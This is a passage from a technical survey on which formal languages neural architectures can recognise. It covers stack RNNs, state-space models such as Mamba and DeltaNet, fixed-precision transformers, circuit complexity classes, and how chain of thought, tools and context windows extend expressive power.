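Context-free grammars also differ in how easily networks learn them. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) describes earlier work by Cagnetta and colleagues on how deep networks learn grammars whose trees all have the same shape. The networks group short sequences that correlate with the task, then repeat this at each higher level of the tree. Choosing the grammar's rules so that these correlations disappear makes learning practically impossible for large problems. The grammars remain context-free, so the difference in difficulty comes from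 the statistics of the training strings.

How often each pattern appears in the training data can also mislead researchers about which languages are hard. Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, built a probabilistic automaton that produces either strings of a's or strings that follow a version of the parity rule, both of which are regular languages. Making the parity strings rarer also changes the typical string length, so a network might do poorly on parity because the strings are rare, because the typical length changed, or because parity is hard for it.

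To separate these causes, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues devised a way to draw training sets in which the automaton visits a chosen state an exact number of times. They measured how far each network's next-symbol probabilities were from the automaton's. As the number of parity examples grew, the transformer's error on one of the parity states levelled off, while the LSTM's fell to about a tenth of that, so more examples did not close the familiar gap between the two architectures.

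A second experiment used random automata with 50 states and ten symbols. Under the usual method, which compares training sets as sampled, error appeared to rise as a symbol became more common, up to about 250 occurrences. When the number of occurrences was controlled, error fell from the start. The trend had been reversed because automata that rarely produce a given symbol tended to be easier to learn for other reasons. Experiments that compare languages without controlling such frequencies, including those on the fifteen tasks, may be confounded in the same way.

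### Stacks that follow several possibilities at once

A deterministic stack tracks one interpretation of its input, but a sentence can have several. DuSell (2023), in *Nondeterministic Stacks in Neural Networks*, gives the example "Mary saw a man in the park with a telescope", where the telescope may belong to Mary, the man or the park. A nondeterministic pushdown automaton can follow several interpretations by splitting into copies, each with its own stack. Recognising some context-free languages, such as even-length palindromes without a marker in the middle, requires this ability.

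DuSell and Chiang (2022), in *The Surprising Computational Power of Nondeterministic Stack RNNs*, attach a nondeterministic pushdown automaton to an LSTM. At each step, the LSTM assigns a weight to every possible transition, such as pushing or popping a particular symbol. The weight of a sequence of transitions is the product of their weights. For each combination of automaton state and top stack symbol, the LSTM then receives the share of the total weight that belongs to sequences ending in that combination. The number of sequences grows exponentially with input length, but an algorithm that reuses work across them takes time proportional to the cube of the length.

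This network can recognise every context-free language, as one would expect from its memory, and DuSell and Chiang prove that it can also recognise some languages that are not context-free. One example is a^n b^n c^n. One group of copies can check that the numbers of a's and b's match, and another that the numbers of b's and c's match. An ordinary nondeterministic automaton accepts if any copy succeeds, so it cannot require both checks to succeed. The LSTM receives information about both groups, so it can. A network's place in the hierarchy therefore depends on both the type of memory it has and how its controller uses that memory.

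DuSell and Chiang trained five kinds of network to predict the next symbol in strings of 40 to 80 symbols and tested them at lengths of up to 100. On w#w, where a binary string appears twice with a marker in between, only the network with a nondeterministic stack was effective. A network with three ordinary stacks was not, although three stacks give it enough memory. To copy a string with stacks, a machine has to reverse the symbols by moving them from one stack to another. Three stacks can do this for w#w at one step per symbol, but the machine gets no extra steps in the middle of the string to make the transfer easier.

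For strings of the form w#w-reversed#w, the middle part supplied the extra steps, and the three-stack network reached the best possible score. The nondeterministic network did too, but its predictions got worse at lengths not seen in training. No network learned to copy a string without a marker.

According to DuSell, nondeterministic stacks also make training easier on deterministic context-free languages, which do not need them. This is probably because the network can spread its weight over many sequences of operations and gradually favour the one that works, whereas an ordinary stack mixes all its operations into one blurred memory.

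Delétang and colleagues found the opposite when they tried a nondeterministic stack on the fifteen tasks. Their version scored only 62.4 on Reverse String, which an ordinary stack solves perfectly. It did solve Missing Duplicate, a context-sensitive task in which the network fills in a hidden symbol in a string that repeats itself. But it still solved that task when they cut the stack down to a single cell, so it was not using the memory as a stack.

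The two groups trained different networks. Delétang and colleagues left out a change to the transition weights that DuSell and Chiang had recommended, because their software did not support the calculation. They also had to train on 16 strings at a time instead of 128 because the stack used so much computer memory. Their test strings were up to 500 symbols long, compared with 100 for DuSell and Chiang.

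## State-space models and transformers that fall short of the regular languages

Korsky and Berwick proved that simple recurrent networks can recognise every regular language, but some other architectures with a fixed-size state cannot. For example, many state-space models, a newer kind of recurrent network, cannot recognise parity. Transformers have no fixed-size state, so they need a separate analysis. At fixed precision and without position signals, they recognise even fewer languages.

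### Recurrences without a nonlinear step

In a state-space model such as Mamba, each number in the state follows the update

h_t = a(x_t) h_(t−1) + b(x_t)

The multiplier a and the increment b depend on the current symbol. Unlike a simple recurrent network, the model does not apply a nonlinear function such as tanh to h before carrying it to the next step. It applies nonlinear functions only to what each layer passes to the next.

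This makes training faster. If one symbol has multiplier a1 and increment b1, and the next has a2 and b2, together they equal one update with multiplier a2a1 and increment a2b1 + b2. A computer can therefore merge neighbouring updates in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on. A text of 1,000 symbols takes about ten rounds of merging, whereas an LSTM needs 1,000 sequential steps.

### Parity in a single number

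A single number h with this update can compute parity. It starts at 1 and is multiplied by −1 for each 1 in the input and by 1 for each 0, with nothing added. On 1011, h goes from 1 to −1, −1, 1 and −1. It is positive exactly when the number of 1s so far is even. Because h is always 1 or −1, rounding cannot change it. Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn give this solution in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*, though a misprint there sets the multiplier for 0 to 0, which would erase the state.

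The solution needs a negative multiplier, which Mamba cannot produce because it computes its multiplier as an exponential. At fixed precision, no solution with non-negative multipliers exists. Nowak and colleagues prove this for floating-point arithmetic, using the fact that when the multiplier is non-negative, a larger old value never produces a smaller new one, even after rounding.

On a string of 1s, every step applies the same update. If the first 1 raises h, the second 1 starts from a higher value than the first did, so it cannot leave h lower than the first 1 left it. By the same reasoning, h never goes down after that. If the first 1 lowers h, h never goes up. Because h has finitely many possible values, it must eventually stop changing. From then on the network gives the same answer for N ones as for N + 1, and one of those answers is wrong. In a stack of layers, the second layer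 receives a constant input once the first has settled, so it settles too.

With a = 0.5 and b = 1, for example, a run of ones takes h through 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, h reaches exactly 2 after 25 ones and stays there. With a = 1 and b = 1, h equals the number of ones read until it reaches 2^24, where it stops increasing.

Sarrof and colleagues had already proved the result under Weiss and colleagues' looser assumption that the whole-number part of a value can grow without limit. A state could then count indefinitely, but each layer rescales its state to a standard size before passing it on, and the rescaled values converge. All the models they surveyed either had non-negative multipliers or used the same multiplier for every symbol. A multiplier of −1 that also applied to 0s would flip the state's sign at every step, so it would not track the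 number of 1s.

These proofs concern strings of any length and do not explain failures on short ones. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, trained Mamba on parity with strings of up to 40 symbols and tested it at lengths from 40 to 256. It scored 0 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Counting to 256 is well within 32-bit precision, and a large enough output network could in principle turn the count into a parity. Grazzi and colleagues point out that this function is hard to learn because its output has to switch each time the count rises by one. When they let the multipliers range from −1 to 1, which required no extra computation, Mamba scored 1.

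### Star-free languages

Non-negative multipliers cannot handle regular languages that are not star-free, and parity is one of these. Regular expressions describe a language using single symbols, alternatives, concatenation and the star, which repeats a pattern any number of times, as in a\*b\*. A language is star-free if we can describe it with "and" and "not" in place of the star.

Many languages that seem to need the star can be written without it by using complement. *Languages recognised by finite semigroups* (2020) gives the example of b\* over the alphabet {a, b}. The complement of the empty language is the set of all strings, so the set of strings that contain an a can be written without a star, and b\* is the complement of that set. The language (01)\*, which contains 01, 0101 and so on, is also star-free. It consists of the empty string and the strings that start with 0, end with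 1 and contain neither 00 nor 11.

The star-free languages are the regular languages that can be recognised without counting modulo any number. Parity is not star-free, because recognising it requires counting modulo 2. Sarrof and colleagues prove that state-space models with non-negative multipliers can recognise exactly the star-free languages.

Their proof uses the Krohn–Rhodes theorem of 1965, which states that a cascade of simpler automata can simulate any finite automaton. Each simpler automaton either permutes its states or acts as a flip-flop, a memory that a symbol can overwrite or leave unchanged. Star-free languages need only flip-flops, which non-negative multipliers can implement. A multiplier of 0 erases the old value so that the increment can replace it, and a multiplier of 1 with no increment keeps the old value.

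In the Flip Flop language, each bit follows an instruction, w (write), r (read) or i (ignore), and the bit after r must repeat the bit after the latest w. For example, w1 i0 r1 is correct, but w1 i0 r0 is not. A state-space model needs two layers, one to store the latest instruction and a second to overwrite a stored bit only when that instruction was w. Transformers often fail on longer strings of this language, although a small automaton can recognise it.

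### The same model in floating point and in integers

The parity proof relies on arithmetic that preserves order, and not all computer arithmetic does. Nowak and colleagues show this with a state-space model that stores its state as a 4-bit unsigned integer, which wraps round to 0 after 15. The state starts at 15. At each step, the model multiplies the state by 1, then adds 8 if the symbol is a 1 and 0 if it is a 0.

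The state starts at 15. The first 1 gives 15 + 8 = 23, which wraps round to 7, and the next gives 7 + 8 = 15. Each 1 therefore switches the state between 15 and 7, while a 0 leaves it unchanged, so on 1011 the state goes from 15 to 7, 7, 15 and 7. The model accepts only at 15, so it recognises parity at every length. Its multiplier is never negative, but the order argument still fails because a 1 takes the larger state, 15, to 7 and the smaller state, 7, to 15.

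With non-negative multipliers in floating point, the model cannot count modulo any number. With p-bit unsigned integers, a single layer can count modulo 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 2^p. The paper's theorem rules out every modulus that is not a power of two, so the abstract's claim that every even modulus is possible is too strong. Counting modulo 6, for example, would also give the remainder modulo 3, which the theorem rules out.

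Floating-point models with negative multipliers recognise the same languages as unsigned-integer models, though they can need more layers. A negative multiplier reverses the order of values, so repeating one update can at most make the state alternate between two values. Counting modulo 4 therefore takes two layers instead of the one an integer model needs.

The integer result depends on wrap-around, but Nowak and colleagues note that machine-learning software often clips an integer at its largest value instead. Clipping preserves order, so a model with non-negative multipliers and clipped integers would again be unable to recognise parity.

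### Tracking a state with several numbers

Parity is the simplest case of state tracking, which means working out a system's state from a sequence of updates. A harder case is tracking the order of five different objects as someone shuffles them, when we can see every move. The objects have 120 possible orders, so an automaton with 120 states can track them, and the sequences of moves that restore the original order form a regular language. Researchers call this problem S5, after the mathematical name for the set of all permutations of five things.

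Negative multipliers are not enough for such tasks. Grazzi and colleagues prove that a linear recurrence cannot count modulo 3 if it updates each number in its state separately with a real multiplier. The update has to mix these numbers, so the multiplier has to be a matrix.

DeltaNet, another linear recurrent network, uses matrices of the form I − βvvᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, v is a vector of length 1, and β originally lay between 0 and 1. For two numbers and v = (1/√2, −1/√2), setting β to 1 replaces both numbers with their average, which erases the difference between them. Setting β to 2 swaps them. Grazzi and colleagues extended the range of β to between 0 and 2, which made swaps possible.

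Any permutation can be made from a sequence of swaps. For example, swaps can count the 1s in an input modulo 3. The state starts as (1, 0, 0), and each 1 swaps the first two numbers and then the last two. The state goes to (0, 0, 1), then (0, 1, 0), then back to (1, 0, 0).

DeltaNet can make only one swap per symbol, but this scheme needs two. *DeltaProduct* (2025) therefore multiplies several DeltaNet-style matrices at each step. With n matrices per step, a single layer can track permutations of up to n + 1 objects. With several layers and enough matrices per step, the model can recognise any regular language.

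Grazzi and colleagues proved the theorem behind this. For an automaton with |Q| states, their construction may need up to 2^|Q| layers, though they suspect that a number proportional to |Q| is enough. Resetting a state is also inefficient, because it takes the all-zero matrix, which requires as many factors as the state has numbers. A diagonal matrix, which multiplies each number separately, can reset the state in one step. Grazzi and colleagues therefore suggest mixing the two kinds of matrix, as Gated DeltaNet and RWKV-7 do.

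The table gives their best scores out of three runs on tasks from the study by Delétang and colleagues. The sLSTM is a recent variant of the LSTM with a nonlinear recurrence.

| Model | Range of multipliers | Parity | Arithmetic modulo 5, no brackets | The same with brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | None | 0.022 | 0.031 | 0.067 |
| sLSTM | None | 1.000 | 0.787 | 0.178 |
| Mamba | 0 to 1 | 0.000 | 0.095 | 0.123 |
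| Mamba | −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.241 | 0.116 |
| DeltaNet | 0 to 1 | 0.017 | 0.314 | 0.194 |
| DeltaNet | −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.971 | 0.260 |

The wider range helped Mamba much less on arithmetic than on parity, as the theory predicts for a model whose numbers do not mix. Arithmetic with brackets is context-free, so the theorems about regular languages do not cover it.

On S5, the number of swaps per symbol mattered as predicted. A one-layer DeltaNet with the wider range learned the task when every input was a single swap or no change. When the inputs could be any permutation, no model worked on sequences much longer than those in training.

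### Newer tests of state tracking

Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, turned the shell game into Python sessions in which commands shuffle the values of five variables and an occasional print statement shows part of the result. They trained models with 280 million parameters on sessions of up to 64 commands. On longer sessions with fewer print statements, only DeltaNet with the wider range tracked the variables reliably, while a transformer of the same size did not.

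They also found that DeltaNet does the tracking in one component of layer 12, which almost always set β to 2, the value that produces swaps. Limiting β in that component to the old range sharply reduced accuracy, but doing the same to any other component in that layer had no effect.

Real programs are harder because some steps are random or hidden. Suppose a program swaps two variables with probability one half and then prints one of them. The model has to assign probability one half to each order, then discard the order that the printout rules out. Scaling the remaining one half back to 1 requires a division, which a linear update cannot do. Without rescaling, the value falls to 2^−150 after 150 repetitions, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to 0. A nonlinear network can avoid this by rescaling at every step.

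Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, tested the wider range, which allows negative multipliers, in a full language model with 7 billion parameters. Three of every four layers are Gated DeltaNet layers, and the rest use attention. The model reached the same accuracy as Olmo 3 7B, a closely matched transformer, on the multiple-choice exam MMLU with 49% fewer training tokens. The two models differ in whole layers, so this result does not show that negative multipliers were responsible. After the main training phase, the hybrid also scored slightly lower on coding, where state tracking should help (17.1 against 19.6). It moved slightly ahead after further training.

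Grazzi and colleagues had earlier compared models that differed only in the range. Widening it barely changed general language modelling but improved DeltaNet's predictions on code and mathematics. Other large hybrids, including Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear, still use Gated DeltaNet with the narrower range.

A wide range and mixing matrices are still not enough for every task. *Yggdrasil* (Santoni, 2026) compared models on five state-tracking tasks, including S5 and parity. LSTMs and GRUs solved all five, while DeltaProduct with four factors solved four, the most of any existing model that can train in parallel.

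These models struggle partly because their update depends only on the current input. A single layer has trouble even remembering the first symbol of a string, because it must store that symbol at step 1 and ignore the same symbol later. Santoni proves that one layer cannot do this if its matrices never enlarge the state and it has finitely many reachable states. In Yggdrasil, each layer's update depends on the state of the layer below, which can record whether the first step has passed. This design can track any finite automaton and solved all five tasks while still training in parallel. Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026) instead return to a nonlinear recurrence in *M2RNN*, which tracks permutations of three objects perfectly at unseen lengths but has to train step by step.

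### Why counting states does not work for transformers

At each position, a transformer's attention layer gives every earlier position a score and uses softmax to convert the scores into weights that add up to 1. The layer then takes the weighted average of the vectors at those positions.

A transformer has to keep the vectors for the whole input. According to Merrill and colleagues, a standard attention layer of the size they used stores 512 MiB for a text of 32,000 tokens, while their Gated DeltaNet layer stores 1.05 MiB for a text of any length. The proof that a recurrent network is a finite automaton relies on counting the possible contents of a fixed number of stored values. The number of values a transformer stores grows with the input, so the proof does not apply to it, even at fixed precision.

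Fixed-precision transformers still recognise only regular languages, but for a different reason. An attention weight smaller than the format's smallest positive number rounds to 0. The weights add up to about 1, so only a limited number of positions can have a weight above 0. A transformer can store the whole input but use only a limited amount of information from it at once.

### What fixed-precision transformers recognise

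Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, determine exactly which languages such transformers recognise. They make these assumptions:

- The model stores every number at the same fixed precision.
- It uses softmax attention, as practical models do.
- Each position attends only to earlier positions and not to itself.
- The model has no position signals, which tell practical models where each symbol stands.
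- It accepts or rejects a string after reading a symbol that marks the end.

The languages are those we can describe by combining statements like "this symbol is an a", for any letter, with "and", "not" and "at some earlier position, this was true". One example is the set of strings that contain an a, later a b, and later still a c. The condition, checked at the end marker, is that there was an earlier c, a b before that c, and an a before that b. The string acbc satisfies it.

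To show that a transformer can evaluate such conditions, Li and Cotterell must account for the rounding of attention weights. An attention layer can check whether something was true earlier by spreading its weight evenly over the positions where it was true. If there are too many of those positions, all the weights round to 0 and the check fails, but a further layer can fix this. The table shows a case where attention can cover only one position.

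| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition true here | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| First layer finds an earlier case | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both of the above | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second layer finds an earlier "both" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Either layer finds something | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first layer fails from position 4 onwards. But because it fails, the row "both of the above" can contain only a few 1s, so the second layer never has too many positions to cover. The last row is correct everywhere.

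Equivalently, a fixed-precision transformer of this kind recognises a language exactly when the language's smallest automaton never returns to a state after leaving it. The parity automaton moves back and forth between Even and Odd, so the transformer cannot recognise parity. It also cannot recognise the language of unnested brackets, such as ()(), because that language's automaton returns to the same state after every pair. A state-space model with non-negative multipliers can recognise this language, because it is (01)\* with different symbols and therefore star-free.

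Yang and colleagues showed that fixed-precision transformers recognise exactly the star-free languages when their attention always picks a single position. Practical models average over positions instead, which makes the class of languages they recognise smaller.

Li and Cotterell trained their idealised transformer and an LSTM on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested both on strings of 41 to 500. The table gives the best accuracy from 15 runs.

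| Language | Does the theorem allow it for transformers? | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined by the first symbol | Yes | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Defined by the last symbol | No | 64.8% | 100.0% |
| One bracket type, depth at most 1 | No | 87.7% | 100.0% |
| One bracket type, depth at most 2 | No | 83.4% | 100.0% |
| Parity | No | 52.1% | 100.0% |

The transformer was perfect on all five languages in the study that the theorem allows and on none of those it rules out. Rounding cannot have caused the failures. As Li and Cotterell say, the test strings were short enough for attention to cover every earlier position evenly in 32-bit arithmetic, so the theorem's limit on attention had not yet taken effect. LSTMs likewise fail at counting long before they run out of bits. The transformers seem to have learned only methods that would still work at low precision.

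The failure on the last symbol comes from leaving out position signals. With them, a transformer can find the most recent symbol, and the one Delétang and colleagues tested solved a task that requires comparing the first and last symbols. But Steifer (2026) uses circuits to prove, in *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders*, that transformers of fixed depth and constant precision cannot compute parity in a single pass, even with position signals, if their width grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length.

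### Circuits as a second yardstick

A Boolean circuit passes an input of fixed length through logic gates to a single answer, so recognising a language takes a separate circuit for each input length. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output, which is the number of steps that must happen one after another. Three classes of circuit matter here, and in all of them the number of gates grows at most as a power of the input length.

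- **AC0** has a constant depth at every length, with AND, OR and NOT gates. An AND or OR gate can take any number of inputs.
- **TC0** also has constant depth, but it adds threshold gates, which output 1 if at least a given number of their inputs are 1.
- **NC1** allows the depth to grow in proportion to the logarithm of the length, with gates that take two inputs.

A transformer has a fixed number of layers and processes all positions within a layer in parallel, so its depth does not grow with the input. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers recognise only languages in TC0 if the number of bits in each value grows only logarithmically with input length. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal later proved the same for state-space models that update each number in the state independently of the others.

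Constant-depth circuits with threshold gates can easily compute parity. One layer of gates tests whether the input has at least one 1, at least two, at least three, and so on. Adding the results with alternating signs gives 1 for an odd number of 1s and 0 for an even number. For 1011, the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 = 1. Håstad proved that without threshold gates, a constant-depth circuit for parity needs a number of gates that grows faster than any power of the input length. Steifer's result follows because AC0 circuits, which have constant depth, polynomial size and no threshold gates, can simulate constant-precision transformers.

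Some context-sensitive languages are easier than parity on this measure. The circuit for length 2n + 1 recognises w#w by checking that the middle symbol is # and comparing each symbol in the first half with its partner in the second, all in parallel. S5 is much harder. Merging the moves in pairs gives the final order of the objects in a number of rounds that grows with the logarithm of the length, so S5 is in NC1. It is also as hard as any problem in NC1, so constant-depth threshold circuits could solve it only if TC0 and NC1 were the same class, and the standard conjecture is that they are not. Permutations of up to four objects can be broken down into steps of modular counting, which threshold gates can do, but permutations of five objects cannot be broken down this way.

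The two measures therefore rank the same languages very differently.

| Language | Level in the Chomsky hierarchy | Memory needed to read it once | Circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains aa | Regular | 2 bits | AC0 |
| Parity | Regular | 1 bit | TC0, but not AC0 |
| S5: moves that restore the order of five objects | Regular | 7 bits | NC1; outside TC0 if the conjecture holds |
| a^n b^n | Context-free | About log2 n bits | AC0 |
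| w#w, with w of length n | Context-sensitive | About n bits | AC0 |

The Chomsky hierarchy classifies languages by the memory a machine needs to recognise them, and memory is what limits a recurrent network. The network takes a step for every symbol, so it can easily carry out long chains of dependent steps, but its state must hold everything it will need later. A transformer keeps the whole input but has a fixed number of layers, so it is limited by circuit depth, the number of steps that must happen one after another.

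A language can be in TC0 without being recognisable by a transformer. The circuit for a^n b^n at a given length only has to check that the first half is all a's and the second half all b's, because the length is built into it. A transformer has to use the same weights at every length. The circuit results are therefore most useful for showing what transformers cannot do. Transformers can represent parity if their precision can grow, but according to Sarrof and colleagues, only with weights that stop working after small changes, which makes the solution hard to learn.

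Steifer designed a task that is hard for recurrent networks alone and for attention alone. The model reads n bits and then a position j, and must output whether the bit at position j differs from the parity of the whole string. A recurrent network reads j only at the end, so its state has to hold at least n − 1 bits. Attention can look up the bit at position j, but at constant precision it cannot compute the parity in one pass. Steifer proves that a model with one Gated DeltaNet layer and two attention layers can solve the task in a single pass.

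## Large language models with written reasoning and tools

A large language model can write out intermediate steps before it answers, which is called chain of thought, and many systems also let it call tools such as a code interpreter. Both can give the model storage outside its own state. The proof that a fixed-precision recurrent network is a finite automaton assumes the network has no such storage. How much the storage helps depends on how much it can hold and whether the model can go back to what it wrote.

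### Writing down each state

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and at constant precision it cannot compute parity in a single pass. Writing lets it take as many steps as it needs, because each token it writes becomes input to the next pass. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, use this to make a transformer simulate any finite automaton. After reading the string, the transformer writes the automaton's start state and then one new state for each symbol. For parity on 1011 it goes like this:

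| Latest token written | Symbol that attention looks up | Next token |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 1 | Odd |
| Odd | 0 | Odd |
| Odd | 1 | Even |
| Even | 1 | Odd |

The last state is Odd, so the transformer rejects the input. Each pass needs one lookup in the input and one in a table of transitions, so the same number of layers works for inputs of any length.

The lookup is the hard part, because the transformer has to find the input symbol whose position matches the number of states it has written. Attention produces averages, so a count of 3 comes out as 3/5 at position 5 and as 3/8 at position 8. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, the transformer also computes 1/5 and 1/8, then rescales the vectors (3/5, 1/5, −3/5, −1/5) and (3/8, 1/8, −3/8, −1/8) to length 1. Both become (0.67, 0.22, −0.67, −0.22). The dot product of two such vectors is 1 only if the counts are equal, so attention can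 pick out the match.

The same method lets a transformer simulate a Turing machine. A transformer cannot overwrite its earlier text, so at each step it records only the new state, the symbol written and the direction the head moved. To find the symbol under the head, it adds up the moves to get the head's position, then looks up the symbol written when the head was last there. Each step of the machine needs only one token.

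What a transformer can recognise therefore depends on how much it writes. For an input of length n, Merrill and Sabharwal give these limits:

| Tokens written before the answer | Languages the transformer can recognise |
|---|---|
| None | Only languages in TC0 (constant-depth circuits with threshold gates) |
| Proportional to log n | Only languages that need memory proportional to log n |
| Proportional to n | All regular languages, and none above the context-sensitive level |
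| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the languages in P |

The context-sensitive limit follows from the amount of memory needed. A Turing machine can store the written tokens and recompute each pass from them with little extra space. If the number of tokens is proportional to n, the amount of tape used is too, so the machine is a linear bounded automaton.

These results assume that the number of bits per value can grow with the logarithm of the text's length, and they use a slightly modified form of the transformer's normalisation step. They prove that suitable weights exist, but Merrill and Sabharwal point out that training might not find them.

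### Reasoning during the input and after it

A recurrent network cannot reread the text it writes. Each token becomes the next input and affects later steps only by changing the state. If the network starts writing only after the input has ended, its state at that point determines everything it writes, so two inputs that lead to the same state also lead to the same text and answer.

For large enough N, for example, a state-space model with non-negative multipliers reaches the same state after N ones as after N + 1, so it cannot recover the parity by writing afterwards. On Steifer's task, which combines parity with looking up a bit, a model made only of Gated DeltaNet layers still needs n − 1 bits of state, even if it can write without limit after the input. An attention-only model at constant precision can use the text it writes, but the amount it has to write grows as a power of the input's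 length.

*On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs* (Zubić, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that writing while the input is still arriving helps. The paper's model pauses after each symbol, writes a token that contains the symbol and the model's current memory, and reads that token before the next symbol arrives.

This removes the main restriction on state-space models, whose multiplier and increment depend on the input but not on the state. Suppose a model stores 0 for Even and 1 for Odd, and reads a 1 while its state is 1. It leaves the state unchanged and writes a token meaning "Odd, 1". When it reads this token, it multiplies the state by 0 and adds 0, which gives Even. It needs only the multipliers 0 and 1, so a model with non-negative multipliers can recognise parity this way.

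Zubić and colleagues prove that a single layer of this kind can carry out any algorithm that reads its input once and whose memory fits into the state. If the state has a fixed number of bits, these algorithms are finite automata, so state-space models that write while reading their input can recognise all the regular languages but no others.

It can also save a lot of memory. Zubić and colleagues use a task in which the input gives a starting number followed by several lookup tables to apply in order, each of which maps the numbers from 1 to N to numbers in the same range. If the start is 2 and the tables are (3, 1, 2) and (2, 3, 1), the first table maps 2 to 1 and the second maps 1 to 2, so the answer is 2. An ordinary program only has to remember the current number and its place in the table, which takes a few times log2 N bits.

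If a state-space model with L layers has to follow L + 3 tables, and each layer holds d numbers of p bits, then d²p must grow at least in proportion to N for fixed L. This is because a lower layer cannot use a result from a higher one, so the model runs out of layers in which to follow the tables. Writing out reasoning after the input does not change this requirement. If the model instead writes one token after each input symbol, a single layer with about log N bits is enough, because the token carries the result back to the bottom of the network.

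The construction requires twice as many updates, and the model loses some of the parallel processing that makes state-space models fast. Its tokens are also vectors of numbers, while a practical model has to choose its tokens from a fixed vocabulary.

### Tools with finite memory

A tool can store information outside the network's state. In *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (2026), Zubić and colleagues examine which tools let a network recognise more languages. They treat the network as a finite-state controller that reads its input, then issues commands, receives replies and produces output.

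One example is a tool with a single bit of memory, which records the parity of the input as it arrives. The command "query" returns the bit, and "flip" switches it. If the controller has 100 states, there are 200 possible combinations of state and bit. A controller with 200 states can therefore store the combination itself and work out every reply without calling the tool.

The same argument covers any tool with a fixed amount of memory. If the tool has |M| possible memory contents, the network needs about log2 |M| more bits of memory to replace it. A notepad that holds 1,000 characters from a set of 64 stores 6,000 bits, so a network with roughly 6,000 extra bits can replace it. The tool may make the task much easier, but the network and tool together still recognise only regular languages.

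Zubić and colleagues add a condition on how the tool gets its information. The parity tool updates its bit one symbol at a time, as an automaton would. If a tool could read the whole input and set its bit by any rule, that one bit could indicate whether the input belongs to a language that no Turing machine can decide.

### An unlimited tape

The result changes when the tool's memory can grow. Zubić and colleagues give the controller a tape that already holds the input, with commands to read the current cell, write a symbol there, move left and move right. To simulate a Turing machine, the controller reads a symbol, looks up the machine's rule for that symbol and state, writes the new symbol and moves. It has to remember only the machine's state, the last symbol it read and which of these actions comes next, so the number of bits it needs depends on the machine and not on the length of the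 input.

If the controller could write only on the cells that hold the input, it would be a linear bounded automaton and could recognise only context-sensitive languages. It is as powerful as a Turing machine because it can also write on as many new cells as the computation needs.

Zubić and colleagues measure the difference with an equality task. The input is u#v, where u and v are binary strings of length n, and the controller must output whether they are the same. Without a tape, it needs at least 2^n states. With fewer, two different strings u and u' would lead to the same state, by the pigeonhole argument used for a^n b^n, so the controller would give the same answer for u#u and u'#u. An LSTM with ten units has at most 2^640 states in 32-bit arithmetic, so it cannot solve the task for n = 641.

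With the tape, one small controller solves the task for every n. On 01#01, it marks the first 0, stores that symbol in its state, moves past the # to the first unmarked symbol, checks that it is also a 0 and marks it. It then goes back and does the same for the 1. When no unmarked symbols are left on either side, it reports a match.

The theorem puts no limit on running time, and this method is slow. The controller has to cross the string twice for each symbol, so a 1,000-bit string takes at least two million moves, or about six million tool calls at three commands per move. If errors were independent, the controller would need an error rate below one in 57 million calls to have a 90% chance of finishing without a mistake.

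A state-space model can serve as the controller. Zubić and colleagues use one layer whose state is a list of zeros with a single 1, and the position of the 1 marks the controller's current state. Each symbol read from the tape selects a matrix that moves the 1 to its next position. These matrices mix the numbers in the list, which Mamba's updates cannot do, so the proof does not cover every state-space model.

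### When the text outgrows the context window

A transformer can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) gives 256,000 tokens as a typical size. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a full window holds about 4.25 million bits. A model with no other storage is therefore a finite automaton, but it has so many possible states that the theorem implies almost nothing about its behaviour on ordinary inputs.

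Longer tasks depend on the software that decides what stays in the window. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, compare several methods, assuming that the window's length and the model's precision are fixed:

| What happens when the text is too long | Memory | Languages recognised |
|---|---|---|
| The software replaces earlier text with a short summary | Constant | Only regular languages |
| The model reads from the front of a queue and writes to the back | Proportional to the input | Those that a deterministic linear bounded automaton recognises |
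| The model reads and writes an external memory | Unlimited | All that a Turing machine can recognise |

Coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex can summarise a long session in this way. After a summary, everything the model retains from the earlier text must fit in the window, so the system has finitely many states however much it writes. These assistants can also write files, which gives them an external memory.

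In the queue method, the input forms a line of tokens. At each step the model reads the tokens at the front and adds one token at the back, and the software removes one from the front. Each token the model writes eventually reaches the front, so the model can use the queue as a tape. Cui and colleagues show that a window of two tokens is enough.

Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, use the context window as a queue. They prove that a transformer with a fixed number of weights at fixed precision, and a window proportional to s, can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve with a tape proportional to s, as long as s is at least the length of the input. The window only has to hold the tape, so older tokens can drop out, whereas Merrill and Sabharwal's construction needs a window that covers the whole chain of thought.

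Their construction copies the whole tape for each step of the machine, so a million steps on a tape of 1,000 cells takes about a billion tokens. A follow-up, *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (2025), reduces the number of tokens per step from s, the number of tape cells, to about s^c, where c can be arbitrarily small if the transformer has enough layers and attention heads. With c = 1/2, a tape of 1,000 cells takes about 32 tokens per step, ignoring constant factors.

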